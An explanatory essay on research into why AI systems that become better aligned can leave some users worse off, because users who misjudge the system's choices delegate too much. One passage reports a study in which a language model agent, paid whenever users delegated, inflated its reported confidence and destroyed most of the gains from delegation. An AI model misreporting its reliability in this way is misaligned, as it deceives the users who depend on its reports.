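# When better-aligned AI makes some users worse off through misjudged delegation

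## Alignment, delegation and what it means to be worse off

Making an AI system better at choosing on people's behalf can leave some of them worse off, because they respond by handing over decisions they would have done better to keep. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, derive this result for users who overestimate how closely an AI system's choices resemble people's. The system in their model gets better on every problem, so the harm comes entirely from how users respond.

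The question has become practical as AI agents have spread. These systems book, buy, write files or send messages with little human oversight. People can read a chatbot's opinion and then ignore it, but they have to decide whether to let an agent act before they see what it does, based on what they believe about it. If that belief is wrong, delegating can leave them worse off even when the agent is good.

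### The terms

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI for policymakers, defines alignment broadly as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. The claim above uses a narrower sense, which is how close the system's choice on a user's behalf comes to the choice that would be best by that user's own preferences. An assistant that books the cheapest flight, leaving at six in the morning, is well aligned with a student on a tight budget but badly aligned with a parent who would pay double to leave after breakfast. Alignment in this sense therefore depends on both the system and the user.

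Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, defined alignment person by person in this way. They measured the values of 121 participants with a questionnaire and worked out which side of an everyday dilemma those values favoured, such as a promotion or more time with the children. They also varied an AI adviser's reasons separately from its recommended decision. When participants picked an adviser to consult, they most often chose the one that argued from their own values to the opposite decision (40% of choices). So people may well like advice that shares their reasons and rejects their conclusion. But once a system acts for them, they have to live with its choice, and the narrow definition concerns only that choice.

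Accuracy is how often the system's answer is right on tasks that have one correct answer for everyone, such as when the last train leaves or how much tax is due on a given salary. Whether to take a smaller payment now or a larger one next month has no such answer. An adviser can be accurate but imperfectly aligned, and people often accept this because the adviser's competence makes up for the difference in aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that clients hand their investments to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and that patients rely on doctors who spend less time on the case than the patients would like.

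An objective improvement is a change that makes the system at least as good on every task and better on some. A new version of a translation program qualifies if it translates every letter and menu as well as the old one did and translates contracts better. A version that improves on average but gets worse at menus does not qualify, and a person who translates only menus could lose from it without misjudging anything. Under the strict definition, a user can't be worse off simply because the system got worse at their tasks.

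Delegation means letting the system decide or act, in full or with some checking by the user. Park and colleagues asked participants which adviser, if any, they would consult, which they would let draft a message for review, and which they would let act for them. The share who refused every adviser was 12% for consulting, 27% for drafting and 38% for acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is more reliable, because both used the same six situations, while drafting used different ones. Many people would not let any adviser act for them, even though one of the advisers matched both the decisions and the reasons that their values favoured.

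The outside option is the value a user gets by not delegating, minus the value of the time and attention they use. He et al. give the example of a donor whom a charity asks for money. The donor can give based on a rough idea of how effective charities are in general, or can spend an evening with this charity's financial statements and give a better-judged amount. The donor's outside option is whichever of these is worth more, after subtracting the value of the evening from the second.

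*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses the example of a software engineer who can build a feature herself, which takes effort but is certain to succeed, or pay a smaller fee to a coding agent that may fail. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the feature is worth 100 to her, she values the effort of building it at 40, and the agent's fee is 10. Her outside option, building it herself, is then worth 60, so the agent is worth using only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. An agent with a 65% success rate would be a bad deal for her but a good one for a slower colleague.

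Even a better-informed agent can fail this comparison. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so opening it gives her 2 on average. Bob has seen one of the values that the box does not contain, but he decides by his own payoff, which is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, depending on chance. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, letting Bob decide gives Alice about 1.92, which is less than she gets by opening the box, so she should decide for herself.

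Misperception is a gap between what the user believes the system will do and what it does. A traveller misperceives the booking assistant if they wrongly assume that it will avoid the six o'clock flight because any sensible person would. Such a belief can lead to over-delegation, which means delegating a task when the outside option is better.

A user can be uncertain about an AI system without misjudging it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study someone who uses an AI system for medical treatment decisions without knowing whether it is working for or against the patients' interests. That person can weigh the best case against the worst sensibly and hold no false beliefs. A correctly informed user is therefore one whose beliefs about the system match the facts, including how uncertain its behaviour is. Such a user can have bad luck but avoids systematic error in deciding when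 to delegate.

### Three measures of the result

"Worse" can refer to the accuracy of the final decision, the user's welfare, or the payoff of an employer or client, and one of these can get worse without the others doing so.

The accuracy of the final decision is how often the answer is right after the person and the system have both contributed. This differs from the system's own accuracy. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more capable AI can lower the accuracy of the final decision when the user double-counts evidence that both the user and the AI already had. A user's welfare is the value of the outcome to them minus the value of the time and attention they put in. An employer or client typically cares more about the outcome than the user does, and less about the user's effort.

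*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) provides figures that can show all three measures changing at once. In its illustrative settings, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Success instead of failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and three tenths of the worker's effort also counts as a loss to the institution. For a worker whose effort on the task counts as a loss of 2 and who has no useful way of checking the system's output, delegating reduces the expected value of success by 1.4 but saves 2 in effort, a net gain of 0.6. The institution loses 2.6 in expected success and saves 0.6 in effort, a net loss of 2. Accuracy drops by ten percentage points even though nobody has believed anything false, because delegating was sensible from the worker's own side.

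The same pattern appears in a small real dataset that Huang and colleagues use to show how one might estimate their model. A clinician reading X-rays matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 of 38 with an AI system's output available. With the output, average time per case fell by about a third. A difference of two cases is far too small to show that the AI did any damage. If the drop were real, though, the patients would be worse off, the hospital probably would be too, and the clinician might well be better off, depending on what the saved time was worth.

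The opening claim is about the user's own welfare, so it holds only if the user is worse off by their own standards, even after counting the effort saved by delegating. A fall in accuracy or an unhappy employer is not enough to show this.

### Worse off than what?

Whether a user is worse off also depends on the baseline. Comparing their outcome with what they would get from the previous version of the system shows whether an upgrade hurt them. Comparing it with having no AI shows whether access to the system was worth having. Comparing it with what a correctly informed user with the same preferences and the same system would get measures the loss from the mistaken belief.

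The same person can be better off against one baseline and worse off against another. Suppose a shopper lets an agent handle both the weekly groceries and the family's birthday presents. Delegating the groceries saves the shopper 20. The presents are slightly wrong, and after allowing for the time saved, the shopper loses 5 on them. The shopper is 15 better off than with no AI, but 5 worse off than a correctly informed user, who would have delegated the groceries and chosen the presents personally. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on the baseline, so people arguing about "harm from AI" may keep disagreeing if they don't state which one they are using.

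On average, access to AI can never make a correctly informed user worse off than having no AI. Huang and colleagues explain that access only adds to the actions a worker can choose from, and a worker who judges the actions correctly can always decline the new ones.

However, understanding how a model reports its confidence does not restore all the gains from delegation. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates, and measured how much it inflated its reported confidence. They calculated that the inflation eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Better beliefs could recover only 29% of that loss. The other 71% would remain even for a user who understood exactly how the model reports, because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs.

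### One upgrade, three users

Suppose delegating a task was worth 40 to a user, after any fee or time spent, and is worth 50 after an upgrade. Users always overestimate this value by 15, so they put it at 55 before the upgrade and 65 afterwards. They correctly judge that the upgrade added 10, even though they overestimate how good the system is.

The table covers three users who differ only in their outside option. It compares each user's outcome with what a correctly informed user in the same position would get after the upgrade.

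| Outside option (no AI) | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade | Change | Correctly informed user, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | delegates, gets 40 | delegates, gets 50 | +10 | 50 |
| 60 | keeps the task, gets 60 | delegates, gets 50 | −10 | 60 |
| 80 | keeps the task, gets 80 | keeps the task, gets 80 | 0 | 80 |

The upgrade makes a user with an outside option of 60 worse off. Before the upgrade, this user expected the system to deliver 55 and kept the task, which was the right decision even though the belief was false. Afterward, the user expects 65 and delegates the task, but the system delivers 50. The user is 10 worse off than with the previous version, with no AI, or with the choice a correctly informed user would make.

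The numbers also fit the software engineer. With a feature worth 100 and a fee of 10, the upgrade raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, but she believes it rises from 65% to 75%. Delegating is worthwhile for her only if the rate is above 70%, so she delegates after the upgrade even though the actual rate is still 10 points below that threshold.

The user with an outside option of 45 was already over-delegating before the upgrade, getting 40 from a task that would have been worth 45 without the system. Half of the 10 gained from the upgrade therefore only makes up for that earlier loss. A fourth user, with an outside option of 52, also delegates throughout and gains 10 from the upgrade, but ends with 50, still 2 less than they would have had with no AI. If a survey asked whether the new version was better than the old one, this user would correctly say yes.

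Any upgrade gives users better results on the tasks they already delegate, and it may also change which tasks they delegate. The better results can only help, provided the improvement is objective in the strict sense, as it is here, where the user at 45 gains 10 and no one else is affected. If all three users had kept delegating as before, nobody would have lost anything, so the loss at 60 comes entirely from the change in what that user delegates. He et al. make the same point about their model, showing that greater alignment on every problem cannot hurt a user whose rule for delegating stays fixed, even if that rule is irrational.

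The user with an outside option of 60 is worse off because they switched to delegating based on a belief that was already 15 too high, not because they switched. A correctly informed user with an outside option of 45 would also have switched, keeping the task when the system offered 40 and delegating it when the system offered 50, and would have ended up 5 better off.

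## How people misjudge what an AI will choose for them

The overestimate of 15 in that example is invented. He and colleagues measured real misperceptions in an experiment. They first posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it in April 2026.

The participants were 300 people in the United States, recruited in January 2025 through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each first made nine choices for themselves, using tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Two choices were about risk: how many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling the bet, and how many of 200 to bet on a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times the bet. One measured patience by asking how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. In four others, participants could give some of their tokens to a stranger. In the last two, they played other participants in a prisoner's dilemma,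 where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and in a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess.

The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen, on average, when acting for a human user in the same problems. They saw its instructions, which mentioned that the user was busy but gave no hint of the user's tastes, so the chatbot could not tailor its choices to them. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average earned ten cents. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but participants did not know this. Before collecting any data, the team pre-registered both hypotheses and the main calculations in *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025).

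### Two kinds of projection

He and colleagues start from the choice that each person would ideally make in a given problem. This depends on the person's type, written θ, which stands for a trait such as generosity or tolerance of risk. The AI's choice equals the average of everyone's ideals plus a bias, which is the amount by which the AI departs from the average person. The model assumes that a user of type θ expects the AI to choose

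ρ · (own ideal) + (1 − ρ) · (average ideal) + r · (AI bias)

where ρ and r both lie between 0 and 1. For a correctly informed user, ρ is 0 and r is 1, so the formula gives the average ideal plus the whole bias, which is what the AI actually chooses.

When r is below 1, the user anticipates only part of the difference between the AI and the average person, which is anthropomorphic projection. When ρ is above 0, the user expects the AI's choice to lean towards their own, which is self-projection. A user can project in both ways at once.

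Self-projection leads generous people to expect a more generous AI and stingy people a stingier one, but these errors cancel out in the average prediction. Researchers can therefore separately estimate r from the average prediction and ρ from how predictions vary from person to person.

When deciding how much of 100 tokens to give, people gave 27.27 on average and GPT-4o gave 48.94, so the AI's bias was 21.67. People predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.68, which is 4.41 above the human average. They therefore anticipated only about a fifth of the bias (r = 4.41/21.67 ≈ 0.20).

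He and colleagues estimated ρ as the slope of a straight line relating each person's prediction to their own choice. In the same problem the slope was 0.35, so a person who gave 10 tokens more than another typically predicted that the AI would give 3.5 tokens more. Someone who gave nothing would expect the AI to give about 22, and someone who gave 50 would expect about 40, when the right answer for both was 49.

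The person who gave 50 expected GPT-4o to give about 10 tokens too few, when it would have done almost exactly what they wanted. They therefore *underestimated* how well its choice suited them. This can happen because r concerns the average person, whereas alignment here depends on each user's own preferences. A low r shows that people as a group expect the AI to be more like people than it is, but not that every user overestimates the AI's alignment with them.

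### The results

The table gives the averages for all nine problems, with the estimates of r and ρ. Amounts are in tokens except in the last two rows.

| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake from 100 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Stake from 200 | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Amount in 60 days worth 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
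| Give from 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give from 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Give from 100, stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Give from 100, stranger gets half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average (0 to 100) | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

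GPT-4o chose differently from people in ways that are hard to guess from its general character. It gave away nearly half of its user's tokens, yet it cooperated only 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. In every problem, the average prediction stayed close to what people chose. An r of 0.5 would mean that predictions were equally far from the human and AI averages. The estimates run from 0.08 to 0.20, and all the 95% confidence intervals lie below 0.5.

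People's predictions in the first risk problem were worse than r indicates. People staked 32 tokens and predicted that the AI would stake 36, but GPT-4o staked only 12. They expected the AI to be bolder than people, and it was more cautious. The formula for r uses only distances, so it gives 0.15, as though people had anticipated 15% of the bias, even though they got its direction wrong. Each staked token returned 1.05 on average, so participants who thought of an AI as a calculating machine may have expected it to stake more.

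The estimates of ρ range from 0.15 to 0.49 and are probably too low, because a single choice is a noisy measure of what a person wants, and that noise flattens the slope. In the six risk and giving problems, He and colleagues could correct for this noise using each person's choices in similar problems, which raised the estimates to between 0.41 and 0.55. The 0.55 estimate, for the gift that doubles, is the least reliable because that problem failed a statistical check on the method. The other five range from 0.41 to 0.50.

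To test whether participants were remembering their earlier answers and repeating them as predictions, He and colleagues added a tenth prediction, about giving from 200 tokens, a problem participants had not faced themselves. People who had been generous in the other giving problems again predicted a more generous AI, while their choices about risk explained much less of the variation in predictions. Some may have scaled up a remembered answer, but the result fits better with people projecting a trait such as generosity onto the AI.

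People may instead forecast the AI's choice correctly and then shift that forecast towards their own choice. If so, r and ρ would add up to 1, but they add up to between 0.28 and 0.60, and to at most 0.66 with the corrected estimates. This self-projection alone therefore can't explain how much of the AI's bias people missed.

### Predicting people instead

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the study with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other people instead of an AI's. Self-projection was about as strong as before. On average across the nine problems, the slope for the AI was 0.87 times the slope for other people. But the new predictions were much more accurate. When choosing how many of 100 tokens to give, the new participants gave 20 on average and predicted that others would give 24, an error of about 4 tokens, compared with 17 in predictions about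 the AI. The model can explain both results, since self-projection cancels out in the average and there is no AI bias to miss when the target is other people. The two groups took part eight months apart and differed in age, so small differences between them mean little.

People can sometimes reasonably predict an AI's choice from their own. Someone who doesn't know how generous others are can treat their own choice as evidence, and if they expect the AI to act like an average person, that evidence applies to the AI too. But a reasonable guess can still be wrong, and GPT-4o's choice did not depend on who was guessing.

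Not every study finds that people project their own preferences onto others. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 people alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's, and their own preferences did not correlate significantly with those they attributed to others. A sample this small could miss a modest correlation, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always project.

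The experiment cannot show why people misperceive AI. Kevin He suggested in Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that the marketing and design of AI products may contribute, along with people's habit of projecting their own opinions onto others.

### Experience with AI

He and colleagues found no clear sign that regular users judge AI better, as they should if people misjudge it because it is unfamiliar. Among people who used generative AI at least two days a week, the self-projection slope was lower by 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of at most 0.16, against a typical slope of about 0.4. Paying subscribers showed no difference, and people who had ever used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who hadn't.

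Heavy users of AI predicted its choices about as accurately as other people. The typical error was about 34 points on a 100-point scale, and heavy users' errors were only about a tenth of a point smaller. People who agreed that AI decides much as humans do made errors about 8% smaller than other people's.

These comparisons are limited because they rely on people's reports of their own use, and nobody assigned participants to gain experience. Participants may also have had the wrong kind of experience, since someone who uses a chatbot to polish emails learns very little about how it would divide money with a stranger.

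### Do people really expect AI to be like people?

Other research suggests that people see AI as quite different from themselves. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports two studies in which participants consistently judged that AI decides by reason and humans by emotion. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found something similar when money was at stake. In April 2024, 72 students played a game in groups of three in which they tried to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess. Each student played once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Lower guesses make sense against opponents who reason further ahead. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the AI models, both of which actually guessed 50. Students who guessed zero explained that they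 expected the models to reason well and to cooperate.

He and colleagues used nearly the same game, and their participants made the opposite mistake. They predicted that GPT-4o would guess 49, much like people, but it guessed 24. The two studies differ in several ways, including the models, the participants and whether the AI was an opponent or acted for a user. Barak and Costa-Gomes also inferred most beliefs from how people played, while He and colleagues asked participants for a number. Still, people predicted the AI badly in both studies, and the contrast makes it hard to claim that they always expect AI to be too human.

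People may also apply different standards to an AI without expecting it to behave differently. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) surveyed 2,658 people in the UK and the US, paying them for matching the most common judgement of what is appropriate. When a language model divided money on someone's behalf, people rated its offers as less appropriate than a person's, although the most common judgement did not shift. The survey measured beliefs about what an AI ought to do, so it can't confirm or refute the estimates of r. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied a separate kind of belief, about whether an AI will get factual questions right.

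### Newer models and personal agents

The two estimates should hold up differently over time. The calculation of r uses the AI's actual choices, so r can change whenever the model does. He and colleagues put the same problems to three other models of the time, and the choices varied widely. Asked how much to give from 100 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing. GPT-4o-mini gave 31, almost exactly what participants had predicted. Using its choice raises r in that problem from 0.20 to 0.94, with participants' predictions unchanged.

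Across the three models, r exceeded 0.5 in five of the 27 cases. In all five, the model's choice was very close to the human average, so participants had little bias to miss. For the larger Gemini model, r never exceeded 0.2. The error is therefore small when a model behaves like people and large when it doesn't, and participants had no way of knowing which kind of model they were predicting.

GPT-4o is long out of date and answered these problems without any reasoning steps, and both facts matter for choices about risk. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a standard theory of risky choice to both reasoning and conversational models. When the odds were stated outright, the fit was almost perfect for GPT-5.1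 (a correlation of 1.00) and much looser for GPT-4.1 (0.53). A current model might be easier or harder to predict than GPT-4o, and nobody appears to have published new estimates of r or ρ for a 2026 model.

Self-projection may last longer, because ρ is calculated without the AI's choices. He and colleagues expect it wherever people with different preferences try to predict a single answer from the same system. A personalised agent complicates this because it chooses differently for different users, so some correlation between a user's choices and their predictions would be correct.

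He and colleagues also measured only beliefs. Their participants never had the chance to delegate, so none gained or lost by it. The paper's account of how these beliefs lead to over-delegation is a theoretical model.

A later experiment with personalised agents does include delegation. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 US adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent and then make 13 new choices. Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning, tried to match the new choices. The agent given the participant's earlier choices matched 74%, and the agent given the written instructions matched 71%. An agent with no information about the participant matched 65%, so personal information helped only a little.

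Participants chose which of the two agents should act for them, and earned 25 cents for each correct guess of how many choices an agent would match. Most acted on their beliefs, with 82% picking an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But among those for whom one agent was better, only 56% picked it, which is not distinguishable from chance. Participants who chose the agent with written instructions typically believed it was the better one, but on average it was worse. The results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4.

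This experiment gives better evidence than the 2025 one that mistaken beliefs carry over into delegation, and it used much more recent models. However, participants had to pick one of the two agents and could not keep the decision for themselves. The experiment therefore shows people choosing the wrong agent, but it cannot show whether they delegate too much.

Even helping to build an agent may not correct a user's beliefs about it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to create agents to represent them in decisions about home energy, such as when to charge an electric car. Each participant answered a survey, then corrected and tested their agent in an interview of about an hour. Most came to feel that it represented them well. But when Fell gave the participants and their agents the same five scenarios separately, their answers only partly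 matched. The agents also resembled one another much more than the people did. Self-projection would produce this pattern, because each person would see themselves in an agent that is more like the other agents than like them. The sample is tiny, however, and participants weren't paid for judging their agents accurately, so the study is more useful as a reason to run a larger experiment than as a measurement of the error.

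## Why an improvement can lower a user's welfare

A mistaken belief about an AI system costs nothing until someone acts on it. A person can be quite wrong about how a chatbot would divide money with a stranger and never ask it to do so. Getting from a mistaken belief to a loss, and to a loss that an improvement brings about, takes an argument with four premises:

1. Users decide whether to delegate a task by how good they think the system is at it.
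2. They think it is better than it is.
3. The improvement raises their opinion of it past the point where they start to delegate.
4. What they give up by delegating is still better for them than the improved system.

If all four premises are true of a user and a task, the improvement makes that user worse off on that task. The second premise follows from the other three, since someone who starts to delegate because they think the system beats their alternative, when it doesn't, must be overrating it. Stating it separately is still useful because correcting the user's overestimate would remove the loss.

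### The donor's three choices

He and colleagues derive the result in a small model, which can be explained using their charity donor from the first section. The right gift for a particular charity differs from the donor's usual gift by an amount ω, which depends on how effective the charity is. The donor doesn't know ω for this charity, but knows that across charities it averages zero and has variance σ², a measure of how widely it spreads. The donor's loss is the square of the distance between the actual gift and the right one, so a miss twice as large produces four times the loss.

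The donor has three options:

- Give the usual amount without looking into the charity. The average loss is σ².
- Spend time and attention worth c on studying the charity, then give exactly the right amount. The loss is c.
- Delegate to an AI system, which knows ω but gives ω + b. It always misses by its bias b, so the loss is b².

The outside option is the better of the first two, with a loss of min(σ², c). In this version of the model, all users have the same tastes, so b is the whole gap between the system's choice and the user's ideal. Lowering b therefore improves alignment for every user on every problem.

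The user notices only a fraction r of the bias, so they expect the system to miss by rb and to cost them r²b². They delegate when

r²b² < min(σ², c)

but delegating is only worthwhile when

b² < min(σ², c).

The rule for when users delegate is a simple case of Proposition 1 in the paper, which also allows for users with different tastes and for imperfect research. When research is imperfect, the loss from doing it is c plus the remaining error. For example, if the noise in the donor's information about the charity has the same variance as charities do, σ², the remaining error is half of σ². This makes research a worse alternative, so delegation makes sense more often.

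Now suppose that σ = 1, r = 0.5, and studying the charity costs more than 1, so the donor's outside option is to give the usual amount.

| Bias b | Loss the user expects from delegating | What the user does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | gives the usual amount | −1 |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | delegates | −3.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | delegates | −2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.30 | delegates | −1.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | delegates | −0.81 |

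Reducing the bias from 2.1 to 1.9 lowers the user's welfare by 2.61. The system is better at every charity, but the user now considers it just good enough to delegate a decision that it still makes badly. These two rows fill in numbers for Example 1 of the paper, which compares a bias slightly above σ/r (2 here) with one slightly below it. Reducing the bias further raises the user's welfare, and once b falls below 1, the user is better off delegating than giving the usual amount.

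In the model, the donor cannot review the proposed gift and correct it. A donor who saw the figure and knew that it was always 1.9 too high could subtract 1.9 and lose nothing. Delegating here means letting the system make the gift itself, as an agent with access to the donor's bank account would. Delegating with some checking raises separate questions.

### The harmful range

Users should delegate only when the bias is below m, the square root of min(σ², c), but they delegate when it is below m/r. They therefore over-delegate when the bias is between m and m/r. This harmful range runs from 1 to 2 in the table.

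The range is wider when users notice less of the bias. With r = 0.8 it runs from 1 to 1.25. With r = 0.2, about the highest value that He and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, it runs from 1 to 5. The loss when a user first enters the range, about m²(1/r² − 1), also grows quickly as r falls. It is 0.56 for r = 0.8, 3 for r = 0.5 and 24 for r = 0.2. Nobody has estimated m for a real task, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show that a large misperception harms users under more versions of the system and makes the worst versions more harmful.

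An improvement makes a user worse off than the previous version did only when it moves them into the range. A user already in the range gains from every further improvement, as the users who were already delegating did in the earlier example. A large enough improvement skips the range. If the bias falls from 2.1 to 0.9 in one release, the donor's welfare rises from −1 to −0.81 without falling first. The model therefore implies that the same total progress can hurt users more when it arrives in small steps.

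Sometimes the user gives up careful work when the AI improves. Suppose studying the charity entails a loss of only 0.64, so that m is 0.8 and the harmful range runs from 0.8 to 1.6. At a bias of 1.7, the donor reads the accounts and gives the right amount, for a loss of 0.64. At a bias of 1.5, the donor delegates instead, for a loss of 2.25.

Proposition 2 describes how over-delegation depends on r, the share of the bias a user notices, when the system stays the same and the cost of attention varies between occasions. With σ = 1 and a bias of b = 1.9, a correctly informed user never delegates, because giving the usual amount is always better. A user who notices more than about 53% of the bias never delegates either, since σ/b is about 0.53. Below that threshold, the user delegates whenever research would cost more than r²b², which happens more often when r is smaller.

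When the bias is smaller than σ, even correctly informed users sometimes delegate, but a user who underestimates the bias delegates too readily. With a bias of 0.8, research is worth doing whenever it costs less than 0.64, but a user with r = 0.5 delegates instead as soon as it costs more than 0.16.

### Who cannot lose

He and colleagues also identify two kinds of user whom an objective improvement can never hurt. One is the correctly informed user, who picks the best of the three options. The improvement raises the value of delegating and does not change the value of the other two options, so this user's best option cannot get worse.

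The other, seen in the earlier example of three users, is anyone whose rule for delegating stays fixed, even if it is foolish. The next table applies both results to the donor, again with a high cost of attention.

| User | Bias 2.1 | Bias 1.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly informed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Never delegates | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always delegates | −4.41 | −3.61 | +0.80 |
| Tosses a coin | −2.71 | −2.31 | +0.40 |
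| Notices half the bias | −1 | −3.61 | −2.61 |

The user who always delegates does very badly throughout, but the improvement can only help them. The user who notices half the bias is more sensible, since they respond to how good the system is, but they are the only one who loses. An improvement can hurt a user only if they hold a mistaken belief about the system and are willing to act when that belief changes.

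A similar result holds for advice. One source of information is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that people who update their beliefs correctly never do worse with the more informative source, whatever decision they face. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that almost nobody who distorts the correct belief in some consistent way has this guarantee.

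In one of Whitmeyer's examples, a gamble pays 20 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so it is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 60%. The chance starts at 50%. A bad test result proves that the gamble will fail, and a good one raises the chance to 56.25%. Someone who reasons correctly declines either way and gets 0. Someone who overreacts to good news and puts the chance at 62.5% takes the gamble and loses 1.875 on average each time the result is good, so they would have been better off without the test.

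People who underreact to information are safer because they can never do worse with some information than with none, but better information can still hurt them. Suppose someone's belief moves only half as far from 50% as it should. A rough test whose good result means a 75% chance of success leads them to take the gamble when they should, and they earn 5 on average. A finer test splits that good result into 62.5% and 87.5%. They read 62.5% as 56.25%, turn down a gamble worth taking, and earn about 4.58 on average. An improved adviser can therefore make an overcautious person worse off than the old one did. This cannot happen in the donor model, where users who overestimate the bias only start delegating too late.

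*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the same idea as an equation for AI advice. The effect of the advice equals its value to someone who used it perfectly, minus a penalty for misuse. Both can rise together, because people may misuse a more valuable AI system more severely. The donor's result can be split the same way. At a bias of 1.9, the system is worth nothing to a perfect user, who would decline it, and the penalty is 2.61. At a bias of 0.9, it is worth 0.19 and there is no penalty.

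Both guarantees from He and colleagues assume that the outside option stays as good as it was. That is reasonable for one donor, but may fail when a whole society changes its habits. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which more accurate AI eventually lowers social welfare, because people put less effort into learning and this erodes the general knowledge everyone draws on. Even a correctly informed user who delegates well could lose because of what other people do. The result holds only under particular assumptions about how effort responds to more accurate AI.

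### How well the premises hold

The model shows that the argument is valid. The argument applies to real users only if its premises are true of them, starting with the premise that people delegate based on what they believe.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this with 240 participants, who repeatedly chose whether to accept a simulated AI system's output or act on their own. The tasks were checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted their choices better than their confidence in themselves did. This fits Ellis and Huang's experiment, in which most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

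But the beliefs people state in a survey can change without much effect on what they do. In the experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI system recommended "Over 21" or "Under 21", and its "Over 21" recommendations were right 73% of the time. Participants who received information about the system's accuracy estimated this figure at 71%, while those who didn't estimated it at 65%. Yet both groups revised their own judgements in much the same way when they saw a recommendation.

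This is a good reason not to infer behaviour from surveys alone, but it is weaker evidence against the premise. The difference in beliefs was only six points, and participants were deciding how far to adjust an estimate, whereas delegation is a yes-or-no decision. A small change in belief therefore has no effect on most people's delegation but a large effect on those close to the threshold. If people do ignore their beliefs when they delegate, their rule for delegating is fixed, so the improvement cannot hurt them.

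Not all users overrate the system. Many people distrust AI, and a few visible errors can make them avoid a system that does better than they do. Too much doubt also hurts users. Arghal and colleagues compare a naive user, who believes an agent's reported confidence, with a sophisticated one, who understands how agents inflate it. In a two-period simulation where every agent reports strategically, the naive user is worse off than with no agent if fewer than 64% of agents are capable. But if more than 73% are capable, the naive user does better than a sophisticated user who is too pessimistic about how many are.

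The argument can still hold if some users overrate the system on some tasks, even if people don't overrate AI in general. Huang and colleagues consider the worker from the earlier example, with an AI system that succeeds 65% of the time. They find that a worker who believes the figure is 70% delegates too much and one who believes it is 60% delegates too little. They measure the loss to the institution, but their numbers also show the effect on the worker.

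Suppose a worker values the effort of the task at 1 and has no useful way of checking the output. The AI succeeds 65% of the time, so delegating loses 1.4 in success, as in the earlier example, but saves only 1 in effort, a net loss of 0.4. The worker delegates because they believe the AI succeeds 70% of the time and so expect to lose only 0.7 in success. If an earlier version had succeeded 60% of the time and the worker had believed it succeeded 65% of the time, they would have expected to lose 1.4 and kept the task. Improving the AI from 60% to 65% therefore leaves this worker 0.4 worse off. An overestimate of five percentage points is enough to cause this loss, regardless of whether AI resembles people.

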